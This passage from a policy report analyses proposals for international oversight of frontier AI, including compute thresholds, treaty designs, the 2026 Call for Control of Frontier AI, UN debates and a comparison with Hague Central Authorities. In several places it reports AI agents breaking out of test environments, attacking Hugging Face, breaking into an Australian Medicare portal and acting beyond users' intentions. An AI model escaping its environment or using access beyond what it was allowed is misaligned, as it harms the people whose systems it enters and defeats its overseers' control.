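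In each design, the limit on chips roughly fits the limit on training. The fit does not last, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, which reduces it by a factor of about 23 in three years. If the trend continued, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had taken 2.3 × 10²⁵ three years earlier, slightly more than the estimated 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. To keep blocking the same abilities, a government would have to cut its threshold to about 4.4 × 10²² FLOP, which a cluster of 16 chips could reach in under three months. These figures are more a warning than a forecast, because the estimate is uncertain and some improvements help only very large models.

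Compute thresholds can already miss efficient models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They describe models of this kind as near the frontier in 2025, yet both fall below a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and anyone can download them.

Cost also matters, because a regulator has fewer actors to monitor when an activity is expensive. On the assumptions above, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes roughly 700,000 H100-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $1.4 million, which many companies and some universities could afford. Belfield is right that the largest runs may become so expensive that only a few firms can attempt them, but the cost of producing a particular dangerous ability can fall even as the largest runs get more expensive.

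Belfield expects the regulator to raise the threshold as the frontier advances. This keeps the number of supervised companies manageable, but the regulator stops watching models that would have caused alarm a few years earlier. Lowering the threshold instead keeps the same abilities covered, but the rule then applies to more and more people. Belfield accepts that big improvements in algorithms, or in training spread across many sites, would make his scheme much less attractive. MIRI takes the other route and restricts research that makes training more efficient. This is at least consistent, but it means policing what scientists write as well as what companies build.

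Adding a test of abilities, as Stauffacher does, deals with large models that turn out to be harmless. It doesn't help with small dangerous models if a model must meet both tests before the rules apply. Applying the rules to any model that meets either test would be safer, although regulators would then need a way to notice small dangerous models.

The usual remedy is to revise the figure frequently. Heim and Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, recommend doing so as often as every couple of months. A national regulator might be able to do that, but the members of a treaty could not if every change needed their consent. This is a strong reason to let a technical body adjust the figure within limits agreed in advance.

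### A framework convention as a route

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and leaves most of the detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols. States could use one to reach any of the five designs in stages. For instance, they might start with a protocol on reporting incidents and add one on inspecting data centres once the technology for inspections worked.

Framework conventions have a mixed record. States agreed one on the ozone layer in 1985 and only two years later adopted the Montreal Protocol, which led to the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals. The climate convention dates from 1992, but its first protocol, agreed in Kyoto in 1997, did not take effect until 2005. Framework conventions are easy for states to join, but states can also easily avoid the more demanding obligations by not ratifying the protocols that contain them. The United States joined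 the climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, so it was not bound by the emission limits.

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They recommend a hybrid treaty with a wide scope and some specific duties from the start, on matters where states already agree. They would also list the planned protocols and their negotiation dates in the original treaty, set up an institution to verify compliance, and offer states economic incentives to join. In a separate 2024 proposal, Cass-Beggs and colleagues list nine possible protocols.

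The early duties under a framework convention on frontier AI would probably have to include reporting serious incidents and designating a competent national body. States can accept both duties without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. They would need to agree on that to accept verified limits on training, and a framework convention can only postpone that argument.

| Design | Regime it copies | What the national body does | Who decides | What triggers action | What happens to a state that refuses |
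|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of states (Trager and colleagues) | Aviation, shipping and money-laundering bodies | Licenses developers and data centres, and enforces the rules | The central body certifies; states apply trade restrictions | Training above about 10²⁴ FLOP; a failed audit of the state | Loses markets for its AI products and possibly its supply of chips |
| Inspection agency (Belfield) | IAEA and NPT | Reviews large training runs and audits data centres | The agency judges compliance; chip-exporting states act on it | Training above a rising threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 | Cannot import advanced chips in quantity until it complies |
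| Halt to superintelligence (MIRI) | Nuclear and chemical arms control | Enforces limits on training and research | The United States and China, each with a veto | Monitoring above 10²² FLOP; a ban above 10²⁴ | Sanctions, then cyber or military attack as a last resort |
| Narrow binding core (Stauffacher) | Rules for the most important banks after 2008 | Not specified for the core | States negotiate the rules; a UN panel reviews the threshold | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP together with exceptional abilities | No stated penalty; access to AI is the inducement to join |
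| Conditional pause (Scholefield and colleagues) | Audits in high-risk industries | The institute tests models; the state carries out any pause | The network of institutes | A threshold set by the institutes, then a finding of unacceptable risk | No stated penalty; trade and shared benefits as incentives |
| Framework convention (Villalobos and Maas) | Climate and ozone treaties | Depends on the protocol | The member states, protocol by protocol | Depends on the protocol | Is not bound by a protocol it does not join |

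## Whether a central body is needed, and where states stand

Researchers and campaigners drew up most of the designs for a central body. In September 2026 a group of governments took up the idea in much vaguer terms, and the United States told the UN Security Council that it did not want such a body.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement at UN headquarters in New York on 21 September. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories make three requests:

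- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

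The Call proposes only to explore an institution, which commits nobody to creating one, and "enable verification" could mean anything from sending inspectors to publishing a common test method. Støre seems to have had a strong body in mind, because he compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the Call does not create an agency, define a threshold or require anyone to run a test, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. The request to companies also has an odd gap, since testing is mandatory only if a government requires it.

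Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Among them were the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The next day Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister had both signed. Other leaders could still sign, and by mid-October Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, counted more than 30 countries, most of them European.

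The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea did not sign at the launch. Only five of the ten members of the international network of AI institutes were on the first list of signatories, counting the European Commission's signature as the EU's. The five missing members included the United States and Britain, whose institutes have had the best access to new models.

The signatories have some leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips, and the EU is a large market. But this leverage does not give inspectors access to laboratories in California, and a Dutch government that withheld chip machines to put pressure on the United States would be confronting its most important military ally.

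### The argument for an institution above the national bodies

The signatories do not set out a full argument for the institution, but the usual one has four steps:

1. Some risks from frontier AI cross borders, so no state can deal with them alone.
2. National bodies cannot verify one another's claims.
3. Voluntary coordination leaves out the states that matter most.
4. States therefore need an institution above their national bodies.

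Komaitis, a specialist in internet policy, agrees with the signatories about testing and independent evaluation but thinks the institution "deserves more thought". He would spread oversight across many national and regional institutes and connect them through shared methods and evidence. A Brookings paper on the architecture of global AI policy also favours a network of forums over a single centre. The Trump administration goes much further and rejects international authority over AI in any form.

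### Cross-border risks and the example of the internet

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that the risks cross borders, but there is disagreement over what follows from that. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council in September that individual countries cannot contain the risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

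The internet is global, but no single institution governs it. Komaitis describes a division of work in which the Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries manage the numerical addresses that identify machines, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates identifiers such as domain names.

Internet security developed in a similar way. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted large parts of the internet, and those trying to stop it had no organised way to work together. The CERT Coordination Center was founded in response, but it did not become a world authority. Response teams formed around different networks, industries and countries, and in 1990 a forum called FIRST began to connect them. Komaitis wants AI oversight to grow like this, with technical skill close to where the problems occur.

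The case of the OpenAI agent and the Australian Medicare portal gives him some support. OpenAI told the Australian government about it months afterwards, in a message to a general email address, according to 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026), a Hungarian report. A named office in Canberra and a legal duty to notify it would have dealt with that failure without the expense of a new world agency.

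However, differences in access weaken the comparison with the early internet. A university that caught the Morris worm had a copy it could take apart, whereas an institute in Nairobi cannot study an unreleased model in California until someone grants it access. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet and says he is borrowing only the general lesson about where to build expertise.

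The internet also has a central body for functions that need one. ICANN coordinates the list of domain names because two organisations could not each decide who owns the same name. Until 2016 it did so under a contract with the US government, which other governments resented for years. In AI, many institutes can run tests, and it is probably better if they use different methods. But a definition of a serious incident, or a threshold for calling states to a meeting, is much less useful if every country has its own. Komaitis's plan itself requires common standards and a way to accredit institutes that can handle frontier systems securely, so someone has to write those standards and decide who meets them.

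Cross-border risk is therefore a good reason to have shared definitions and national offices that can contact one another. A small secretariat could provide the definitions. Justifying an agency with its own inspectors would also require an argument about trust.

### Whether national bodies can verify one another

The second step does not always hold. From 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile bases under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, without an international agency. Two governments that distrust each other may even prefer this arrangement, because each relies on its own inspectors.

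The claim is much stronger for other states. Washington and Moscow each had something the other badly wanted to see, so they could trade access. Kenya has no frontier laboratory to open in return for a visit to an American one, and it would have little else to bargain with.

Bilateral deals also multiply quickly. If 30 states checked one another in pairs, they would need 30 × 29 / 2, or 435, agreements. Most states have no frontier developer to inspect, so most of those agreements would be pointless. But even if only two of the 30 states hosted a developer, 57 pairs would include at least one host, and each pair would have to negotiate its own terms on access and secrecy. With a common body, all 30 states would join one agreement, and a small state would get the same report as a large one.

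A network of institutes could also share reports. Komaitis proposes trusted ways to exchange sensitive information and "pathways to controlled model access" for accredited institutes. Access is the weak point. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from Britain's institute, although it was skilled and on good terms with the companies. Accreditation would presumably have made no difference.

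A central body would not necessarily have done better, because it would need access to the same models, from the same companies, with the consent of the same host states. A treaty would give it a modest advantage, but only if the host states had signed. The body would have a right to complain if a host state broke its promise, and a refusal of access would affect all the members at once instead of one ally.

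### The states outside voluntary arrangements

Voluntary cooperation leaves out important states. China is not in the network of institutes, and the United States has turned against most of the UN's work on AI. But no state has to ratify a treaty either, so a host state that stays out of a network can stay out of an agency for the same reasons. The third step is therefore an argument for giving those states a reason to join, such as access to chips or markets, which a network could offer just as well as an agency.

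Supporters of a central body reasonably reply that they need not wait for every country to join. The G7 countries created FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989, without a treaty. It began with 15 countries and the European Commission, and it issued its forty recommendations against money laundering in April 1990. Most of the world has since adopted them in some form, including many countries that had no part in writing them.

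FATF's history shows that a new body need not take a decade, but it is a less helpful precedent on membership. FATF's founders included the United States, Japan, Switzerland and Luxembourg, and so most of the major banking centres. An AI body founded by the Call's signatories tomorrow would have few frontier developers to apply its rules to, much as FATF would have lacked major banking centres if it had started without New York and Zurich. The signatories could still agree on an incident format or pool their testers.

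FATF is also closer to a network than its reputation suggests. It has a small secretariat, and the people who assess a country's laws come largely from other member governments. An AI body built this way would provide much of what Komaitis wants, with national experts doing the reviews and a common office keeping them comparable. The choice between a network and a central body seems less sharp than either side makes it sound. In practice, the two sides disagree over whether an authority above the states may enter a laboratory or declare that a state has broken the rules.

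AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, objects to international coordination as a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues that governments have lost control of companies, not of a technology, and that a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. FATF partly answers his objection about speed. But Spielkamp is right that the European Commission does not need a new institution before it uses its powers over general-purpose models, which it has had since August. His alternative is limited, however, because those powers do little for a country outside the EU.

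### The Security Council and the American objection

France held the Security Council's presidency in September and called a ministerial meeting on AI for the 23rd. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. AI also came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate that week, compared with five speeches four years earlier.

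France argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous knowledge of cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, which would make it an international security issue and so a matter for the Council. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. France had not signed the Call two days earlier, so not signing evidently does not mean a state opposes international rules.

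Four guests from outside government also spoke. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels for sharing news of threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for systems to let states evaluate frontier models and verify what others were doing. The fourth guest was Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July.

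The requests from Altman and Amodei are notable because the rules would bind their own companies, although the same rules would also bind their competitors. Experts can add pressure, as about 400 scientists did with a letter in October, but only governments can join or refuse an institution.

Speaking for the United States, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He urged governments to build their own expertise and institutions, and to cooperate mainly by sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). His reason, according to 444, was that nobody can effectively regulate a technology that people do not yet fully understand.

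The United States had been moving toward this position for some time. It supported a General Assembly resolution on military uses of AI in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025, warning of a "global governance regime" with centralised control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In February 2026 the American representative Lauren Lovelace said the United States would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News (2026).

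Part of this objection deserves to be taken seriously. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, including governments that would like AI rules to protect them from their own citizens. Rules agreed now might also fit the technology badly in two years. The argument that governments know too little to act is weaker. It would justify a slow start on regulation, but Lovelace was opposing a panel of scientists whose task is to improve understanding. The United States has also not applied the argument consistently at home, since it used export controls against a particular frontier model in June. It evidently thinks that governments can know enough to act, and wants to make those decisions itself.

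Limited cooperation is compatible with this objection. That same week, the United States agreed to a channel with China for AI incidents, which gives no one authority over either government.

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, took a position between those of France and the United States. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he says that governments cannot leave public safety to private companies, and promises to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards". Britain will pursue this through its G20 presidency in 2027. He also praises the British institute's close work with the United States, which may help explain why Britain was not among the first signatories.

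China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, arrangements for emergencies and closer cooperation across borders. He accused some major powers of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony", according to the Russian trade site CNews (2026). His remarks suggest that China wants a larger role for the UN and a smaller one for its rival. None of the reported remarks includes an offer to let foreign inspectors into China's data centres, so it is unclear whether China would allow this.

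Russia's deputy ambassador was more direct, telling the Council that people must keep control of AI but that each state should decide on those controls for itself. He wanted any international dialogue to take place between governments and proceed by consensus. A consensus rule gives every participant a veto, which would make it very difficult to create a strong institution.

### What the existing bodies can do

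The General Assembly agreed by consensus in August 2025 to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. But when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States insisted on a vote and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The United States objected strongly, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China.

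The UN selected the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates to serve three-year terms. The panel must publish an annual report that brings together existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It can also respond to events. In September it published a brief on the risk of losing control of AI, which examined how OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face two months earlier.

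The UN panel works from existing research, so it depends on what others have found and are willing to share. The General Assembly did not give it a laboratory or the power to demand a model from a developer. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, encouraged frontier developers and AI safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The UN cannot require them to do so. The panel can still be very useful to a ministry that would otherwise get its science from the companies, and its findings could support a common definition of an incident.

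The Global Dialogue brings governments together to discuss policy and look for agreement. All 193 UN members can take part, which matters to countries that no other AI forum invites. When the General Assembly created it, the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, and China jointly asked for full inclusion, respect for sovereignty and help building technical skills. Oversight of frontier models was not central to these requests. The Dialogue could host negotiations on an institution if its members wanted them, but it cannot impose standards on states or give orders to developers.

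Neither UN body performs verification or has a mandate to. The Dialogue convenes states on a schedule rather than when a model crosses a threshold. An institution like the one in the Call would have to add verification and threshold-triggered meetings, or the Assembly would have to change the existing bodies' mandates.

China has also promoted its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. States usually have to ratify such an agreement before a new organisation can begin work, and the World AI Cooperation Organization's stated purposes do not by themselves imply a right to inspect anyone.

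It could help developing countries get technology and training, and China would gain influence by providing them. But the American government is very unlikely to accept oversight of frontier AI by a body that China leads. The institutes' network has the opposite problem, because it includes the United States but not China. If the two groups develop separate test methods, a central body would later have to reconcile them.

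### The November vote on a Russian draft

In late November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI, co-authored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. 72news' *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports that the resolution's title refers to supporting the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and lists Brazil, India and China among the states in favour. The draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing nations, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). The draft does not cover military uses.

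The vote was 79 to 57. Russian accounts report 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, reports 47. The UN figure is better. It also brings the total to 183 votes, the same number the committee cast on a sand and dust storms draft it approved in the same batch.

The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December, so the committee's approval is not final. The Assembly usually confirms what the committee approves, since all UN members belong to both. Even if adopted, the resolution would not bind states, because General Assembly resolutions on such subjects are recommendations.

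The 79 to 57 vote on the Russian draft does not show how many states support or oppose global oversight of AI. Norway, for example, voted against the draft two months after launching the Call for an international institution. Canada and Australia had also signed the Call, and Canada, speaking for itself, Australia and New Zealand, described its objections to the draft as mainly procedural. Russia, which wrote the draft, had told the Security Council that controls on AI should be national.

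States were voting both on the UN's role as a forum for civilian AI and development and on Russia's handling of the draft. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before it had properly begun. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Mexico voted for the draft but asked states to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the Dialogue's second session.

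None of these reasons concerns inspectors, capability thresholds or the power to stop a training run. Russia itself said that its draft created no duplicate processes. A government could sensibly vote yes to get cheaper access to AI and still refuse inspections of its data centres, or vote no because it distrusts Russia's motives and still sign a treaty creating a strong inspectorate. To find out where states stand on oversight, someone would have to ask them a different question, such as whether to open negotiations on an institution with a stated right of access to models.

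## How regulating frontier AI differs from handling family and civil cases

States that cannot agree on a central body for AI could still try the Hague method, in which national offices deal with one another directly and no authority sits above them. The case for doing so is an argument from analogy:

1. Central Authorities let states with different laws cooperate on individual cases.
2. Oversight of frontier AI needs cooperation between states with different laws.
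3. The conditions that make the Hague model work also hold for frontier AI.
4. The Hague model should therefore carry over to frontier AI.

Central Authorities make cross-border cooperation possible in family and civil cases, though slowly. Few people who study AI policy doubt that AI oversight also needs such cooperation. ENSURED (2025), a research project on global governance, starts from the view that national approaches alone cannot regulate AI effectively. The argument for using Central Authorities in frontier AI oversight therefore depends on whether the conditions are similar to those in family and civil cases. Mostly they are not, although the differences matter much more for some requests than for others.

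No published proposal seems to apply the Hague model to frontier AI, so the comparison is this report's own analysis. People who design AI institutions usually borrow from other models. For example, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* models cross-border enforcement on the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* looks at nuclear liability, vaccine injury compensation and environmental law.

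### The HCCH's own work on AI

The HCCH follows AI, but its interest is in courts and contracts. For example, a Japanese company's purchasing software might agree a price with a German seller's software, and the goods might never arrive. A model law adopted by the UN's trade law commission in 2024 recognises such contracts and has rules for attributing the software's actions to a person or company. HCCH's *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2026) notes that the model law leaves some questions open, such as which connecting factor applies if the parties never chose a court or a law.

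The HCCH's members have so far asked its secretariat to do little more than monitor AI and other digital developments. In March 2026 they told it to continue, "subject to available resources" (HCCH, *Conclusions & Decisions*, 2026). The secretariat will report back in 2027, and the members would have to decide separately on anything more ambitious, such as a new legal framework.

This HCCH work could eventually help a person harmed by an AI system find the right court. It does not concern safety tests, incident warnings or access to unreleased models, so it is not evidence that the HCCH is building an oversight system for frontier AI.

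### Which state is responsible, and who asks

Courts sometimes struggle to decide where a child was habitually resident, but they are looking for a single place. A frontier model can have strong ties to several states at once. Suppose a Californian company trains a model in Norway, runs it on servers in Ireland and sells it to a bank in Kenya. Norway could stop the training, Ireland could shut down the servers, Kenya could forbid the bank to use the model, and the United States could give orders to the company.

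Lawyers already face a version of this problem with harm on the internet. HCCH's *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2024) describes two approaches in EU case law. Under the "mosaic" approach, an injured person can sue in every country where part of the harm occurred, but only for that part. Under the other, the person can sue in the country where their life is centred. An expert told a European Parliament committee that the mosaic approach would be untenable for disputes in virtual worlds. It would be just as awkward for a faulty AI model, since forty regulators could each be responsible for a small part of the same problem.

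A treaty could avoid this by choosing one fact. For organisations that exist mainly as shared software and have no conventional headquarters, HCCH mentions the location of the core developers as a possible connecting factor. That would work better for frontier AI, because there are few developers and their locations are well known. The treaty could also copy a safeguard from the 1980 child abduction convention, which uses the place where the child lived immediately before the removal, so that nobody can change the answer by moving the child. An AI treaty could likewise use the developer's location when training began.

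The developer's location could serve as the connecting factor in AI cases, as habitual residence does in custody disputes. Either one sends a case to a state close to the evidence. But the courts in a custody dispute have nothing to gain from the result, while the state where an AI developer is located may gain a great deal from the developer's success.

AI cases also often lack a natural applicant. A parent whose child has disappeared usually finds out quickly and has a strong reason to pursue the case. The Australian government, by contrast, did not notice when an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents that a minister tabled in parliament in November. The agent got in early on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not email Services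 Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. The agency was therefore unaware of the breach for 83 days, and OpenAI knew about it for at least the last 29 of them.

OpenAI was best placed to start the case but also had the most reason to delay it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that the breach might not have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

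An unreleased model may not have harmed anyone. A ministry that wanted test results would have to apply on behalf of the public, based on a suspicion, and its officials would probably not pursue a late reply as persistently as a parent in a family case does.

### The scale of harm and the balance between states

When the Hague system fails, the harm to a family can be terrible, but it does not spread to other cases. A system that returned children in 39% of applications in 2021 is still worth having because each return fully achieves its purpose, but catching 39% of dangerous AI models could be worth very little if the worst one were missed. Hague requests normally involve two states, whereas dozens of governments might ask one host state about the same model in the same week.

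But many AI incidents are much smaller than this. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents had done things their users did not intend. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent in the Medicare case had read patients' records. If most of the other incidents were similarly contained, they resemble an ordinary caseload that national offices could work through one at a time, as Central Authorities do.

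Central Authorities also have a selfish reason to help one another. Ireland had dozens of abduction cases in each direction in 2025, so an Irish official has reason to answer a Polish request because an Irish parent may soon need Poland's help. In AI oversight, the United States would receive most of the requests and have little reason to send any.

Britain's experience in June 2026 suggests what happens without that balance. After the US government barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, the prime minister's office lobbied the White House for a British exemption (Ingham, 2026, *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*). Britain had to rely on political goodwill because no treaty gave it a right to an answer. When the US government eased the ban a fortnight later, it let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms (South China Morning Post, 2026, *US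 eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*).

The balance probably also affects whether states ratify a treaty. By September 2026, two years after the Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature, only the EU had ratified it, and it needs five ratifications to take effect. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article, cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments get credit for supporting it as soon as they sign. By contrast, a government that only signs the child abduction convention gets no practical benefit, because it has to join fully before it can ask other members to return children. Two years is still early, though, since the abduction convention took three years to enter into force and needed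 only three members.

### Proof and security

A judge in a return case usually has to establish only where the child lived, who had custody rights and whether the other parent agreed to the move. School records, messages and witnesses can settle much of this. The judge does not have to work out which parent would look after the child better.

Whether an AI model is safe is a much harder question. Experts disagree about which tests matter, and the developer holds most of the evidence and can object that it contains trade secrets. There can also be an enormous amount of it. After the Australian breaches, OpenAI said its models were helping it search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated chips at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. No court and few AI security institutes could repeat that search.

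Following the Hague method, a state could limit its request to facts that a competent outsider could check, such as which version of a model the developer had tested for the ability to attack computer networks, what tools the testers gave it and what the model managed to do. The requesting state would still decide how to respond, much as the child's home court still decides custody after the child is returned.

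National security is a harder obstacle to overcome. It rarely comes up in a dispute over a child or an unpaid invoice, so states can accept Hague conventions that let each of them decide when a request for evidence or service threatens its security. The same wording in an AI treaty could let a state withhold nearly everything other governments most want to know. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that decisions about who may use frontier models are moving out of open politics and into national security. It notes that the threshold for choosing which models the US government previews before release is classified. A foreign government asking about a model might therefore not be allowed to know whether the US had previewed it.

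Host states also have reason to distrust the governments that ask them for information. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of the companies that supply computing power, gives examples from both main host states. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens and companies to help the country's intelligence services when told to, and in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to make Microsoft give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. If governments can demand this of private companies, neither country will expect the other's AI regulator to keep secrets from its own intelligence services.

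### Speed and reversibility

Hague applications took an average of 207 days in 2021. That is too slow for frontier AI, where an incident needs a response within hours and a model can be superseded within months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. If another state had asked about Fable 5 on its release date and waited 207 days, the answer would have described a model superseded about four months earlier.

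A court can send a child home, although this becomes harder to justify once the child has settled. Whether anyone can undo the release of an AI model depends on how the developer distributed it. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) points out that most leading models run on servers the provider controls, so the provider can cut off access. Anthropic did this for every customer in June. In that sense a hosted model is easier to withdraw than a child is to return, though withdrawing it does not undo harm it has already caused.

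Once a model's weights have been published or stolen, nobody can recall it. According to Solicitors Journal, the US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and failed because the software had become freely available around the world. The most capable models still need a great deal of hardware, which limits who could use a stolen copy. But for models with published weights, other states need answers to their questions about the model before release, when the developer and its government are probably least willing to share information.

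### Two requests compared

Suppose a mother takes her child from Brazil to the United States without the father's consent. In the same month, Brazil's health ministry starts to worry about a Californian model in the country's hospital software, and wants to see test results showing whether an attacker could trick the model into revealing patients' records. Suppose also that both governments have designated a national body for frontier AI, and that the American one is CAISI, which tests models for the Commerce Department.

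| Step | The father's application | The ministry's request |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start the case | The father applies to Brazil's Central Authority | The ministry decides to ask, although nothing has gone wrong yet |
| 2. Describe it | He identifies the child, the grounds for return and a likely address | It names the model, but may not know which version the hospitals use or which tests exist |
| 3. Send it | Brazil's Central Authority writes to the US State Department's Office of Children's Issues | Brazil's designated body writes to CAISSI |
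| 4. Get the other office to act | The convention requires the American office to look for the child and seek a return | **The request stalls here.** No agreement obliges CAISSI to obtain the results or share them |
| 5. Settle a dispute | An American judge applies the exceptions in the convention | The US government decides for itself, with no outside review |
| 6. Finish | The child goes home, and a Brazilian court decides custody | Brazil reads the results and decides whether its hospitals may use the model |

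The first three steps are mostly paperwork, and the AI version could start as soon as both governments had named an office. At step 4, a treaty could oblige the United States to reply, but CAISSI would still need either the developer's permission or a legal power to demand the results, because developers give it access to their models voluntarily.

If Congress supplied that power, the request would reach step 5, but it would stall there whenever the US government cited national security. By this point, the father's case is before a judge who does not work for the Office of Children's Issues and gains nothing if the child lives in Ohio rather than Bahia. The ministry's request would still be with a government that may benefit from refusing it. A treaty could create an independent panel to review refusals, but a host state would have to show the panel its secrets or let it rule without seeing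 them. It is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting either.

The 1970 Hague convention on taking evidence may already offer a limited way round this. If a Brazilian patient sued over leaked records, and the convention applied between the two countries, the Brazilian court could request documents from the developer, and an American court would handle the request. But this requires a lawsuit, which usually comes only after someone has been hurt, and the ministry wants the information before then.

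### A better analogy within the Hague system

A defender of the analogy could object that this compares the Hague conventions at their best with AI at its worst. Parents fight over habitual residence, judges decide cases on allegations nobody has had time to test, and most courts miss the six-week target. The system is still useful, so AI would not have to meet every condition perfectly either.

That is fair, but intercountry adoption gives the defender a better comparison than child abduction. HCCH documents on adoption distinguish "States of origin" from "receiving States", and most countries are mainly one or the other, so the system does not depend on each state sending and receiving similar requests. The two sides also have unequal funds. In March 2026 the HCCH's members encouraged one another to donate so that delegates from states of origin could attend the next review meeting in person.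 An adoption case also begins before anyone has been harmed. Two offices assess a future risk before a step that is hard to undo, and each relies on a report from the other that it cannot fully check. This is much closer to a state deciding whether to allow the use of a foreign AI model in its hospitals.

The adoption model addresses the missing applicant and the imbalance between states, and it requires checks before harm occurs. It doesn't help with national security. The receiving state's power to refuse consent also gives it less control over AI. An adopted child cannot settle in a country that refuses permission, whereas Brazil could keep a model out of its hospitals but would find it much harder to stop individual Brazilians from using it online. The developer could also train the model and use it internally without asking Brazil.

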